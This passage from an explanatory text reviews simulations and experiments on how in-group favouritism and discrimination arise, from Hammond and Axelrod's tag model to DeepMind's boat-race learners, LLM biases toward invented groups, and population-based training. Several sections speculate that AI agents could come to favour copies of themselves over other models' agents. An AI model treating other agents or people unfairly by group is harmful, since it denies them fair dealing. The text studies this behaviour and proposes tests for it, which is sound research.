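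The version without colours comes from Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*. They removed the colours, the rule that offspring stay next to their parents, or both, and ran each variant 30 times at each of six levels of benefit. Cooperation took hold with or without colours, but only if offspring stayed close to their parents.

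Colours made a difference later. When help gave the recipient twice what the helper gave up, the share of cooperative interactions ended up more than 40 percentage points higher with colours than without. When it gave four times as much, the gap was below 10 points. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that markers maintain cooperation but do not create it. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from the model, which casts doubt on the claim that markers maintain it. On either account, favouritism does not start cooperation.

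Colour is a useful cue in this world because it predicts kinship well. In the standard simulation, about three quarters of all neighbouring pairs descend from the same immigrant, compared with 89% of neighbouring pairs that share a colour. An ethnocentric agent therefore gives almost all its help to near-copies of itself, most of which follow the same rules and help it in return. It also rarely turns away a relative, because 95% of neighbouring relatives share its colour.

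Ethnocentrism loses its lead when agents stop interacting with their neighbours or when colour becomes a less reliable sign of kinship. If agents meet four random partners per cycle instead of their neighbours, 86% of them end up helping nobody and only about 10% are ethnocentric. If offspring stay near their parents but differ from them in colour 30% of the time, humanitarians overtake ethnocentrics, because agents that help only their own colour now refuse too many of their relatives.

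Biologists distinguish two versions of this mechanism. In the green-beard effect, one gene produces both a visible marker and the tendency to help others who have it. In the armpit effect, separate genes produce the marker and the helping, so a mutant can keep the marker and stop helping. Hammond and Axelrod's agents are of the second kind, so free riders of the same colour can exploit their cooperation.

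Ethnocentrism doesn't require an agent to know which group it belongs to. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) simulated 40,000 agents that never compared a partner's marker with their own. Each agent carried only a list of which markers to help. When helping required only a small sacrifice, the population still formed clusters whose members shared a marker and helped only partners who had it. An AI agent could likewise favour a label consistently without representing itself as a member of any group.

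### How often like must meet like

Similar agents can also be brought together without a grid. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2022), in *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism*, leave out geography and ask how often agents with the same strategy have to meet for parochialism to prevail. In their model, helping lowers the helper's payoff by $C$ and raises the partner's by $B$, where $B > C$, and one group makes up a share $s$ of the population. With probability $p$, an agent meets someone with the same strategy. Otherwise it meets a random partner. A strategy is a list of the groups that an agent helps, so a Muslim and a Christian who both help only Christians have the same strategy.

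Egoists, who help nobody, always do better than agents who help outsiders but not their own group, because those agents give up more and receive nothing extra. Once the agents who help only outsiders are gone, agents who help everyone lose to parochial agents, who help only their own group. The two do equally well when they meet their own kind. In random meetings, a partner's behaviour depends on the agent's group and not on its strategy, so an agent who helps outsiders gives up more without being treated any better.

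This leaves parochial agents and egoists. A parochial agent earns $B - C$ whenever it meets its own kind. In random meetings it pays $C$ if the partner belongs to its group, which happens with probability $s$. It therefore does better than an egoist if

$$p\,(B - C) > (1 - p)\,sC, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{sC}{B - C(1 - s)}$$

If help gives its recipient three times what the helper loses, as on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, a group that makes up a quarter of the population turns parochial once $p$ exceeds 11%. The threshold is 20% for a group of half the population and approaches a third for one that includes nearly everyone. Small groups become parochial more easily because their members seldom have to help someone they meet by chance.

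The result depends heavily on what "like" means. Bilancini and colleagues point out that universal cooperation can survive if agents are sorted by what they do in an encounter rather than by their whole strategy, so that anyone who cooperates tends to meet a cooperator. When AI agents all run on the same model, $p$ is close to 1, and the random meetings in which parochial agents outdo universal helpers hardly ever occur. Under the formula, such agents then have a reason to cooperate but almost none to exclude anyone.

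### From inheritance to imitation

Like the replicator equation, Bilancini and colleagues' model covers imitation as well as inheritance, because it assumes only that strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. Many evolutionary models allow both readings. In one of the rules that McAvity and colleagues use, the agents around a cell, including its present occupant, compete to fill it, and agent $i$, with payoff $\pi_i$, succeeds with probability

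$$q_i = \frac{e^{k\pi_i}}{\sum_j e^{k\pi_j}}$$

This is the softmax function, which also turned a learner's scores into probabilities. The larger $k$ is, the more likely the agent with the highest payoff is to win. A win can represent the winner's offspring moving into the cell, or the occupant staying and imitating its most successful neighbour. *Ethnocentrism Interference Example*, from Northwestern's CCL, describes a version of Hammond and Axelrod's model and accordingly calls the inheritance of strategies "genetic or cultural".

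In the cultural reading, the agent copies its neighbour's colour along with its behaviour, which is a problem because people can adopt a neighbour's opinion of foreigners but usually not the neighbour's ethnicity. If behaviour spreads without colour, the correlation between them that made colour a useful cue may be lost.

Imitation can also produce a kind of group selection. According to theories of cultural group selection, groups differ in their learned customs, and the customs of successful groups spread because outsiders adopt them or join those groups. A custom that is costly to the individual can then persist if the group attracts imitators faster than free riders undermine it. This process does not require deaths, unlike the conquests that Choi and Bowles simulated.

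Hales and Edmonds (2018), in *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism*, built a simulation in which this happens and agents cannot copy ethnicity. Its 1,000 agents never die or reproduce. Each has a permanent ethnic marker and a cultural tag, such as a style of dress, that it can change. Each also has its own definition of the in-group, which may depend on ethnicity, cultural tag, both or neither. It has one rule for insiders and one for outsiders.

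In every cycle, each agent picks a partner from its in-group, or from all agents if it has no in-group, and decides whether to donate. A donation gives the partner twice what the donor gives up. The agent then compares its payoff with that of a random agent from the whole population and, if the other agent did better, copies all of that agent's traits except the ethnic marker. Traits also occasionally change at random, the ethnic marker ten times as often as the others.

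A group in this simulation starts when an agent adopts an unused tag. If a second agent copies it, the two begin donating to each other, and others join by copying them because they are doing well. Eventually a member stops donating and does better still, so others copy it. The remaining donors then do badly and leave by copying agents with other tags, until the group's tag dies out. About 80% of groups never get beyond one member. Cooperation lasts only because new groups form faster than free riders destroy the old ones.

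With two ethnicities of equal size, more than 90% of encounters led to a donation. On average, about 80% of agents defined their in-group by cultural tag alone, and almost all the rest required both the same tag and the same ethnicity. About 40% of donations crossed ethnic lines, compared with the 50% expected without discrimination. Agents who also require the same ethnicity are at a disadvantage in a new group, because two founders of different ethnicities won't help each other and the group may never become established. But results varied widely between runs, and in some runs the agents who excluded the other ethnicity took over.

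So favouritism still emerged when agents imitated each other instead of inheriting their traits, but most of it was now based on the marker that agents could copy along with the behaviour. Hales and Edmonds add that their agents copy a successful agent wholesale, without working out which trait made it successful. They think cooperation would be unlikely to emerge if agents could pick out single traits for their own benefit.

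### A model of prejudice that spreads by copying

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, make the attitude itself the marker. In their main experiment, 100 agents belong to five subpopulations that they cannot leave. Each agent has a level of prejudice, $\alpha$, of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Its group consists of the agents that share both its subpopulation and its level of prejudice, and all others are outsiders.

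The agents decide whether to donate by comparing reputations, which run from −5 to +5 and rise with each donation. The rule that comes to dominate is to help anyone whose reputation is at least as good as one's own. Prejudice enters when the other agent is an outsider, because the donor then multiplies the outsider's reputation by $1 - \alpha$. Suppose a donor with a reputation of 3 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. An unprejudiced donor gives. At a prejudice of 0.5, the outsider's reputation counts as only 2, so the donor refuses. Its own group considers the refusal justified and does not think any less of it. (Taken literally, the formula also improves the standing of outsiders with a negative reputation, which is hardly what one would call prejudice.)

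After 5,000 such encounters, about a tenth of the agents revise their strategies. Each picks another agent to copy, either from its own group or from the whole population, and is more likely to pick one with a high payoff. It copies that agent's entire strategy, including its prejudice, with small random changes. Whitaker and colleagues describe this step as both reproduction and learning.

Prejudice became established within 10,000 rounds of copying, along with a high level of cooperation inside groups. By then agents mostly interacted with their own group and learned from it. Occasional random changes were enough to start this process even in a population that began without prejudice. A few agents with the same prejudice keep the payoff they would lose by helping outsiders, and they maintain a good reputation with each other. Their reputation elsewhere suffers, but this has little effect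 if they get most of their help from insiders. Unprejudiced agents continue to help outsiders who do not reciprocate.

When Whitaker and colleagues fixed how often agents dealt with outsiders and how widely they copied others, prejudice was lower when groups had more contact, especially if agents learned from the whole population. Learning from the whole population also increased cooperation. More subpopulations made it harder for prejudice to prevail, provided agents were willing to deal with outsiders. Whitaker, quoted in GlobalSpec's article *Prejudice*, explained that unprejudiced groups can then form alliances without being exploited.

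The full headline of that article extends prejudice from humans to robots. The news site Udayavani reported that machines could easily show prejudice, and quoted Whitaker as saying that autonomous machines could become susceptible to it if they were able to identify with discrimination and copy others. This suggestion has a basis in the scientific paper, whose abstract mentions possible implications for autonomous systems because prejudice does not require sophisticated thinking.

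The simulation does establish that much, but its agents were short lists of numbers, and it involved no robots or machine learning. One of the numbers was a level of prejudice, a variable the researchers had defined in advance. Its value could evolve, but the agents could not invent a new way of treating outsiders, and the worst they could do to anyone was withhold a donation. The possible values were also lopsided, since no setting of $\alpha$ lets an agent overrate an outsider in good standing. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022) models stereotypes that can be too favourable as well as too harsh. These stereotypes often turned negative, but under benign conditions they became positive and cooperation between groups flourished.

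Whitaker's own statement is narrower than the headline because it covers only machines that copy others. Whether it applies to AI agents depends on what they copy, from whom, and who decides this.

### What AI agents inherit and copy

Many AI agents are copies of a single model and share all their parameters. A marker that identifies the model, such as its name or writing style, therefore predicts their behaviour even better than colour did on the grid, and would be an excellent cue for deciding whom to help. But selection cannot favour one copy over another if they do not differ. Companies also run more copies of a model because customers want them, whereas only help from neighbours improved the chances of reproducing for Hammond and Axelrod's agents.

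A market with several models could come closer to the simulation. Suppose agents from different companies work side by side, customers choose whichever agents get the most done, and agents get more done when others help them. A model whose copies helped only one another could then take customers from a model whose copies helped everyone, as ethnocentrics take cells from humanitarians at a border. This would be selection between whole models, and it would happen only if customers did not notice or did not mind that the agents were uncooperative towards other models' agents.

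Developers also fine-tune many models from a common parent. Each descendant starts with everything the parent had learned, but its later changes are not random mutations, because a developer chooses what to train for. Fine-tuning can give a model a new name and manner without changing how it treats outsiders, or change how it treats outsiders without changing its name and manner. After a few rounds, a model's resemblance to its relatives may be a poor guide to how it will behave. In the simulation, humanitarians did better than ethnocentrics when markers became unreliable in this way.

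Distillation is more like imitation. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually because the teacher performs well. The student can pick up habits that did not contribute to the teacher's success, as Hales and Edmonds's agents do when they copy all of a successful agent's traits. Unlike those agents, the student learns from a selection of outputs, and the developer can remove those that show favouritism. If the selection contains no dealings with outsiders, it is hard to predict how the student will treat them.

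The closest thing AI agents have to culture is the text they pass around, such as prompts, instructions and saved memories. An agent can adopt another's notes without any change to its parameters, and can drop them just as quickly. A system that scored many teams of agents and gave the prompts of the best teams to the worst would nearly reproduce the imitation step in Hales and Edmonds's simulation. In such a system, an instruction to answer requests from one's own team first could spread because it raised scores, or merely because it was in the same prompt as good advice about debugging. The instruction would not need a random mutation to appear, since the text used to train language models contains many appeals to put one's own side first.

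Prejudice in such a system may depend on how widely its agents copy one another. In Whitaker and colleagues' simulation, learning from the whole population kept prejudice lower than learning within groups, which suggests letting teams draw on everyone's prompts, not only their own. A simulation of a hundred agents trading donations is weak evidence for a design rule, but developers could test this one easily, because they can change who copies from whom without retraining the model.

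## Reinforcement learners that sort partners by colour

On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, colour was a useful cue because agents inherited it together with their behaviour. A learner without relatives can discover a similar cue from experience, and may come to prefer purple partners if most of its good partners have been purple. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges partners by a visible trait because that trait has correlated with quality in the past. Kenneth Arrow described it in 1972 for employers who cannot tell in advance how well an applicant will work. Taste-based discrimination, by contrast, comes from liking one group better.

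*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports statistical discrimination in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind. The networks were tiny by today's standards and were not trained on human text, so any bias had to come from the reinforcement learning.

### A game about finding the right partner

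The players face a Stag Hunt. In the story behind the game, two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, while a hunter who gives up on the stag gets only a hare. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $R = 3$ | $S = 0$ |
| Player defects | $T = 1$ | $P = 1$ |

Any payoffs with $R > T \ge P > S$ make a Stag Hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperative partner. With the numbers in the table, cooperating is better if the partner cooperates with probability above one third. A player's main problem is therefore to find a cooperator.

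Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues worked out what four kinds of player would earn. If half of the partners that a player picks by colour turn out to cooperate, their formulas give these totals:

| How the player chooses partners | 2 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By colour only, and never leaves a defector | 3 | 12 |
| By colour, but leaves defectors | 3.75 | 21 |
| By colour at first, then only players it has seen cooperate with anyone | 4.5 | 22.5 |
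| Knows from the start who cooperates | 6 | 24 |

Leaving defectors adds only 0.75 over two rounds but 9 over eight. A learner that maximizes its reward should therefore judge partners individually if it can tell them apart and has enough time.

### The boat race

To test this, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a small video game based on David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Six players stand on a river bank. Apples grow along the river and on the far bank, and each apple on the far bank is worth one point to the player that eats it. A boat has two seats and moves only if both are taken. Before each race, players have time to walk around and choose a boat and a partner.

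A player in a boat can paddle or flail. If both players paddle, the boat moves forward one cell every three time steps. Flailing has only a 10% chance of moving the boat at each step, and it makes a paddling partner lose half a point. Paddling counts as cooperation and flailing as defection. A new player who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned about 800 points on average by paddling and 490 by flailing. When paddlers were rare, flailing earned more, as expected in a Stag Hunt.

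Each episode has either two or eight races. Every player is either purple or teal and keeps that colour across episodes. It also has a badge, a pattern of four dark or light pixels that identifies it but changes with every episode. The colour is easy to see but carries no information about the individual. The badge lets a learner recognize a particular player, but only if the learner attends to it and remembers how that player rowed.

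### Twenty bots with a pattern to learn

The learners trained with bots, which are agents whose behaviour no longer changes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had made them by rewarding some networks for paddling and others for flailing, and then fixing their parameters. Each training community had 20 bots:

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | $n$ | $10 - n$ |
| Teal | $10 - n$ | $n$ |

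Every community had ten cooperators and ten purple bots, and only the link between colour and cooperation varied. At $n = 5$, colour was uninformative. At $n = 8$, 80% of the purple bots and 20% of the teal ones cooperated. At $n = 10$, colour predicted cooperation perfectly. In each episode, five randomly chosen bots from the 20 joined the learner.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained four kinds of learner. They used two gradient-based methods, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that lets a network carry information from one moment to the next. For each kind, they trained one purple and one teal learner in each of the 11 possible communities, once with two races per episode and once with eight, for a total of 44 learners.

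After training, every learner played 50 test episodes with bots it had never met, in a community where colour and cooperation were unrelated. A learner that still chose partners by colour was following a pattern from training that no longer held.

### How strongly the learners sorted by colour

The researchers counted how often a learner shared a boat with purple cooperators ($P_{pc}$), purple defectors ($P_{pd}$), teal cooperators ($P_{tc}$) and teal defectors ($P_{td}$). From these counts they calculated a discrimination index:

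$$D = |P_{pc} - P_{tc}| + |P_{pd} - P_{td}| - |P_{pc} - P_{pd}| - |P_{tc} - P_{td}|$$

The first two terms measure sorting by colour, and the last two measure sorting by behaviour. Suppose a learner rows 40 times with purple partners and 10 times with teal ones, and half of each group are cooperators. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it rows 40 times with cooperators and 10 times with defectors, and each group is split evenly by colour, its index is −30.

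In simulations, players that always chose one colour usually scored between 28 and 48, and players that always chose one kind of behaviour between −48 and −28. Random choice usually gave a score between −10 and 10. The learners' scores were as follows:

| Memory | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
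| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

These figures appear to be averages over learners from all the training communities, including the unbiased one, which would explain why they are well below 28. Learners from the most biased communities often sorted by colour about as thoroughly as the game's rules allowed.

Only the learners with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first, so they made some use of what they saw during an episode. Learners trained on eight races also discriminated less than those trained on two. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction reduces the incentive to discriminate. Memory cannot explain the difference between the eight-race and two-race learners, because it appears in the first race, before anyone has rowed, and also in learners without memory.

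The index rose roughly in proportion to the bias of the training community. The theory had predicted a threshold instead, because a learner that maximizes its reward should exploit even a weak correlation fully. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect that the learners were hedging, since the five bots drawn for an episode often did not match the community's overall pattern. Alternatively, training may have stopped too early. The policy gradient changes a choice more slowly when the difference in payoff is small, so learners in mildly biased communities may have needed more time to exploit the correlation fully. Either way, the result suggests that developers can make agents discriminate less by reducing the bias in training, even partially.

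None of the four kinds of learner got rid of the bias. V-MPO with memory and eight races had the best chance, because eight races are enough to row once with each of the other five players and then choose a cooperator, but even these learners did not reliably ignore colour. All four kinds behaved more like the player in the first row of the payoff table, which never leaves a defector, than like any of the more discerning players. Learners from very biased communities had no trouble finding partners of the right colour, so the bias did not persist because learners were unable to get the partners they wanted. Competition for popular partners cannot be the whole explanation, because the index depended on where the learner had trained.

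*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind's research, gives a more favourable summary, in which an agent's ability to process information determines whether it learns to choose partners on their individual merits or relies on statistical discrimination. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that memory reduces discrimination, because no learner came to choose partners entirely on merit.

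### Why this is not loyalty

The mechanisms in the evolutionary models cannot explain this result. The learners had no ancestors, so they had no relatives that colour could have helped them recognize. They also had no rival groups. Any two players could share a boat, and the apples on the far bank grew back faster than six players could eat them, so one pair's success did little or no harm to the others.

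The learners also followed the colour that had predicted cooperation, whether or not it was their own. The evidence is indirect, because the index does not record which colour a learner prefers. Learners from the unbiased community also had colours, but they sorted slightly more by behaviour than by colour. If reinforcement learning alone had made learners prefer their own colour, these learners should have sorted by colour as well.

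In terms of the weights *a* and *b*, the learners gave no weight to anyone else's payoff, since their reward depended only on their own apples and rowing. They had no reason to help purple players or harm teal ones. When they passed over a teal cooperator, that player lost a good partner because the learners had misjudged it.

Loyalty and statistical discrimination can lead to the same choice of partners until circumstances change. If the purple players began to defect, a loyal purple agent would stay with them, while a purple agent that had learned its preference from past results would eventually look for teal partners. Reliable information about individuals should also make a statistical discriminator less biased, but it need not affect an agent that values the group for its own sake.

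Statistical discrimination can nevertheless persist after the correlation that produced it disappears. In the test communities, colour was no longer informative, but the learners still relied on it because their parameters reflected their training. Further training in an unbiased community would probably reduce this reliance, since learners trained there from the start did not show it. An AI agent trained in one environment and deployed in another may never get this further training.

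### When learners create the correlation themselves

In the boat race, the researchers built the correlation between colour and cooperation into the community. A learner can also form a false belief about groups that do not differ, because its choices determine what it observes.

Suppose 80% of both purple and teal partners cooperate. A learner tries one partner of each colour and then always picks the colour with the better record. In 32% of cases, one of these two partners cooperates and the other does not. The learner then never returns to the colour of the partner that didn't cooperate, so it never finds out that both colours cooperate equally often. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic models, describes such situations as learning traps. It cites a model by Komiyama and Noda in which each decision-maker does what looks best at the moment,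 and society can underestimate a group indefinitely. This is unfair to the group and can also be inefficient.

Language models can also develop biases of this kind. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models assigning tasks to members of invented groups came to treat the groups very differently, although the groups did not differ. The models' assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse. Greater ability therefore does not automatically prevent such biases, even though memory reduced discrimination in the boat race.

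The learners from the unbiased boat-race community avoided the trap. It probably helped that their policies gave every choice some chance of being picked, so they kept trying both colours for a while, and that players had to row with someone else when their favourite partner was already in a boat. Whether a learner gets trapped therefore depends on how much it explores, which the developer partly controls.

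### Separate norms for each group

Learners can also come to treat groups differently without treating either worse. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, simulated 500 agents, each with one of two fixed markers. The agents meet in pairs and choose between two actions. Each earns 1.5 if they choose the same action and 1 if they do not. It makes no difference which action they agree on, as when two people choose which side of a path to walk on.

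Each agent has two probabilities of choosing the first action, one for partners with its own marker and one for partners with the other marker. It also has an aspiration, the payoff it expects. If an action pays more than the aspiration, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it with that kind of partner, and if it pays less, the agent becomes less likely to do so. The probability $p$ of the action just taken changes to

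$$p + (1 - p)\,l s \quad\text{if } s \ge 0, \qquad\qquad p + p\,l s \quad\text{if } s < 0$$

Here $l$ is the learning rate and $s$ is the payoff minus the aspiration, scaled so that its largest possible absolute value is 1. With an aspiration of 1.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, one success raises a probability of 50% to 75%, and one failure lowers it to about 44%. Like the policy gradient, this rule changes an agent's behaviour based on that agent's own rewards, without imitation or inheritance. However, it is not gradient descent and involves no neural network.

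The outcome depends on the aspiration:

- At 1 or below, no outcome disappoints the agents. They keep doing whatever they happened to do early on, and about half of their meetings succeed.
- Between 1 and 1.25, almost all meetings succeed. Agents with the same marker settle on one action among themselves, and each of the two groups does so independently. The whole population also settles on an action for mixed meetings.
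- Above 1.25, disappointment dominates. The agents go on choosing more or less at random, and again only about half of their meetings succeed.

In the middle range, the two groups can end up with different norms even though the rules favour neither. Agents eventually coordinate almost as well with outsiders as with their own group, so this is not parochialism, though it may look like it for a time. In the standard version, three quarters of an agent's meetings are with its own group, so norms within groups form first. Until a norm for mixed meetings also forms, agents do better with insiders even though they have no bias against outsiders.

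When Ozaita and colleagues made one of the actions more rewarding, markers lost their influence and all agents chose that action with every partner. In *The emergence of segregation* (2020), a preprint of the same study, they also simulated two separate populations. The norms within marker groups matched across the two populations in only 20% of runs without migration, but in every run with frequent migration.

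The model described people less well. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022) gave participants blue or yellow virtual hats and had them play a similar game in groups of 10 or 20. In nearly all groups, everyone settled on the same action regardless of hat colour. A simplified model in which agents ignore markers fitted the results better than the original.

Ozaita and colleagues gave the original agents separate probabilities for their own group and the other group, so the distinction between groups was part of the design. The boat-race learners received only an image of their surroundings and had to learn that colour was useful.

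### Meaningless labels and an imposed bias

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning can also divide a population along lines unrelated to visible markers. Its simulated agents discuss a list of yes-or-no questions in pairs. Each agent has adjustable weights that determine its opinions, and a separate estimate of how far it can trust each of the others.

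Suppose one agent tells another its opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that the listener would have given to this opinion being correct, and $q$ the probability that the speaker is unreliable, in the sense of saying the opposite of the truth. The listener should then expect to hear this opinion with probability

$$Z = p\,(1 - q) + (1 - p)\,q$$

The opinion is either correct and honestly reported, or incorrect and reversed. If the listener agrees with a speaker it trusts, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, $Z$ is 0.82 and the message is unsurprising. If it agrees equally strongly with a speaker it distrusts, with $q = 0.9$, $Z$ is 0.18. $Z$ is equally low if the listener disagrees just as strongly with a speaker it trusts.

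After each message, the listener takes a gradient step that raises the logarithm of $Z$, which makes the message less surprising in hindsight. The step can change the listener's opinion, its trust in the speaker, or both, and the one it was less sure of changes more. So the listener comes to trust a speaker more when they agree and less when they disagree. If it distrusts the speaker, it moves its opinion away from what it heard.

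Caticha and colleagues derived this rule as the best way for one student to learn from one possibly unreliable teacher. When a whole population uses it, the agents split into two camps, and each agent agrees with and trusts members of its own camp and distrusts the other. Small differences at the start determine which camp each agent ends up in.

The researchers then gave every agent a label, A or B, unrelated to the questions, and made a fraction $f_b$ of the agents biased. Before a biased agent updates, it adds $b$ to its perceived agreement with a speaker who has the same label, and subtracts $b$ for a speaker with the other label. On this scale, zero is neutral. If $b$ is 0.5, a mild disagreement of −0.3 becomes an agreement of 0.2 when the speaker has the same label, so trust in the speaker grows. When the speaker has the other label, it becomes a disagreement of −0.8, and trust falls.

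Simulations of 100 agents with different values of $b$ and $f_b$ produced four collective states, which physicists would call phases.

| Bias | Whom agents trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| None, or very few biased agents | Their own camp, regardless of labels | Two opposed camps unrelated to labels |
| For the same label, common among agents | Their own label | Divided along the labels |
| For the same label, strong but less common | Their own label | Divided, but not along the labels |
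| Against the same label, common among agents | The other label | No consistent camps |

In the third state, unbiased agents stay divided in opinion along lines unrelated to labels, while biased agents still trust those who share their label. This state is stable. With $b = 1$ and half of the agents biased, the alignment between labels and opinions stayed near 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, even when the simulation ran 2,000 times longer. With $b = 0.5$ and all agents biased, the alignment reached 0.60.

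The last state has no stable camps because the agents' loyalties conflict. Two A agents may each trust the same B agent and adopt its opinions. They then agree with each other, but their bias makes them distrust each other.

Label-based discrimination thus appears only after Caticha and colleagues add a bias by hand. In the unbiased version, the learning rule never uses the label, so the label could not have affected any agent's trust. The simulation therefore does not show that a meaningless label is harmless without an added bias. Nor does it show whether agents that were free to use the label would begin to do so, as some of Wu and colleagues' models did with invented groups. It does show that a bias which spreads through repeated interaction can reorganize a whole population, which an audit of single agents would miss even if it measured $b$.

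Caticha and colleagues also tested the learning rule on a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by giving it messages from fictional colleagues. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 cases, and its trust in 86.0% of 712. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so this is evidence about how it responds to a conversation, not about training. The researchers have not yet tested whether groups of real language-model agents enter any of the four states.

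### What comes from learning and what from data or design

Reinforcement learning by itself makes agents sensitive to whatever predicts reward, which can include a partner's colour. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that, even without group markers, two rules for choosing partners push policy-gradient learners towards cooperation, provided that the learners differ enough from one another. When markers don't predict who is a good partner, learners gain nothing by discriminating by group, although a run of bad luck can still teach them to do so.

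A lasting preference for a particular group needs a further cause. In the boat race, that cause was the composition of the training community. Ozaita and colleagues built the distinction between own and other group into their agents, and Caticha and colleagues built in the preference itself. Learning alone did not lead agents in any of these studies to prefer a label because it was their own.

AI training could easily supply the missing correlation, however. Suppose a developer trains copies of one model to work in teams that sometimes include agents running on other models. The copies get used to one another's habits, so they may cooperate better among themselves than with the others. A learner would then find that partners who write as it does are more useful, and could come to prefer them. Writing style plays the role of colour here, and because the agent's own colour predicts cooperation,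 statistical discrimination would look just like loyalty to its own group.

Developers could test whether an agent favours copies of itself out of loyalty or because similarity has predicted helpfulness. They could put the trained agent among unhelpful copies of itself and helpful agents of other kinds, with reliable records of how each had behaved. An agent that switched to the helpful strangers would have been using similarity as a cue. One that stayed with the copies might be loyal, or it might still be following an outdated cue, as the boat-race learners did when they kept to a colour that no longer meant anything. To find out which, the developers would have to continue training under the reversed conditions and see whether the preference disappeared once it reduced the agent's reward.

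## Selection added on top of gradient training

The boat-race learners changed only through their own rewards. Developers can also train many agents at once and replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, which restores some of the reproduction and death that an ordinary training run lacks. In population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues described in 2017, each agent learns by gradient descent under its own settings, such as the size of its training steps. Periodically, copies of high-scoring agents replace low-scoring ones, and the copied settings change slightly at random. The copies keep everything their parent has learned. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian.

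### A reward that evolves

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues used population-based training to give selfish learners a reason to cooperate. The learners played two games in groups of five and earned one point for each apple they collected.

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if a nearby reservoir is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and a player who goes to clear it earns nothing for the work. Each game starts without any apples, so if nobody cleans, nobody eats.
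- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples close by, and stop growing once a patch is bare. Picking quickly benefits the picker but ruins the patch for everyone.

Players can also tag each other. A tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target, so players can use it to punish freeloaders.

Each agent consists of two neural networks. The policy network chooses the actions and learns by gradient descent. The reward network adds an internal reward to the points from the game:

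$$\text{total reward} = \text{points} + u(e_1, \dots, e_5)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_5$ measure how much each of the five players has earned recently. An apple counts for half as much after about 27 of the game's 1,000 steps. If $u$ rises with the other players' earnings, the agent is rewarded when they eat, which amounts to a positive *a*.

Only selection and small random mutations change the reward network; the gradient never does. Because selection is based on points scored in the game and not on the internal reward, a reward network cannot survive just by making that reward easy for its agent to get.

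### Whose success counts

Wang and colleagues varied how the 50 agents were matched into groups of five. Matching was either random or assortative, meaning that the agents that had recently cooperated most played together, as did those that had cooperated least. Wang and colleagues also varied whose points determined which reward networks survived. Either each agent had its own reward network, which survived based on that agent's points, or all five players shared one, which survived based on the group's total.

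| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 points for the group | About 400 points |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Somewhat better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose a player who cleans gives up 10 apples and produces 6 extra apples for each of the five players. The cleaner ends up 4 apples worse off, so selection favors reward networks that don't make their agents clean. If all five players share a network that makes them clean, each gains 20 apples. Assortative matching has much the same effect, because agents who clean mostly play with others who clean. Without a reward network, however, the players had no reason to clean, whoever their partners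 were.

Sharing a reward network worked about as well as a hand-written reward that penalized inequality. It worked less well when the network used the players' expected future earnings instead of their recent ones, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict those earnings.

Even when the reward networks were selected by the group's points, the policy networks were still selected by the points of individual agents. So selection acted on individuals and groups at once, but on different parts of the agent. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the group became a unit of selection because groups conquered each other, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote group selection into the scoring rule. They suggest thinking of the shared reward network as a cultural norm, which can spread independently of how well any individual does.

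### No rival groups, but some room for spite

Neither game contains a rival group. The five players can help or harm only one another, and the reward network has no input for anyone else. The experiment therefore has no weight *b* on outsiders.

The reward networks compete, since those whose groups earn little disappear. But the groups play in separate copies of the game, so they cannot take anything from each other. A group can win only by collecting more apples and avoiding tagging. In terms of the Price equation, altruistic groups have more descendants without any war. This is good evidence that selection between groups can produce cooperation without hostility when groups cannot attack one another.

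Selection does introduce a comparison that the learners' own rewards lack. An agent that learns from its points alone has no reason to care how many points others have, but its survival in the population depends on doing better than they do. Suppose one of $N$ agents gives up $c$ points to take $d$ points from one of the others. The average of its $N-1$ rivals falls by $d/(N-1)$, so the agent improves its position relative to that average if

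$$d > c\,(N - 1)$$

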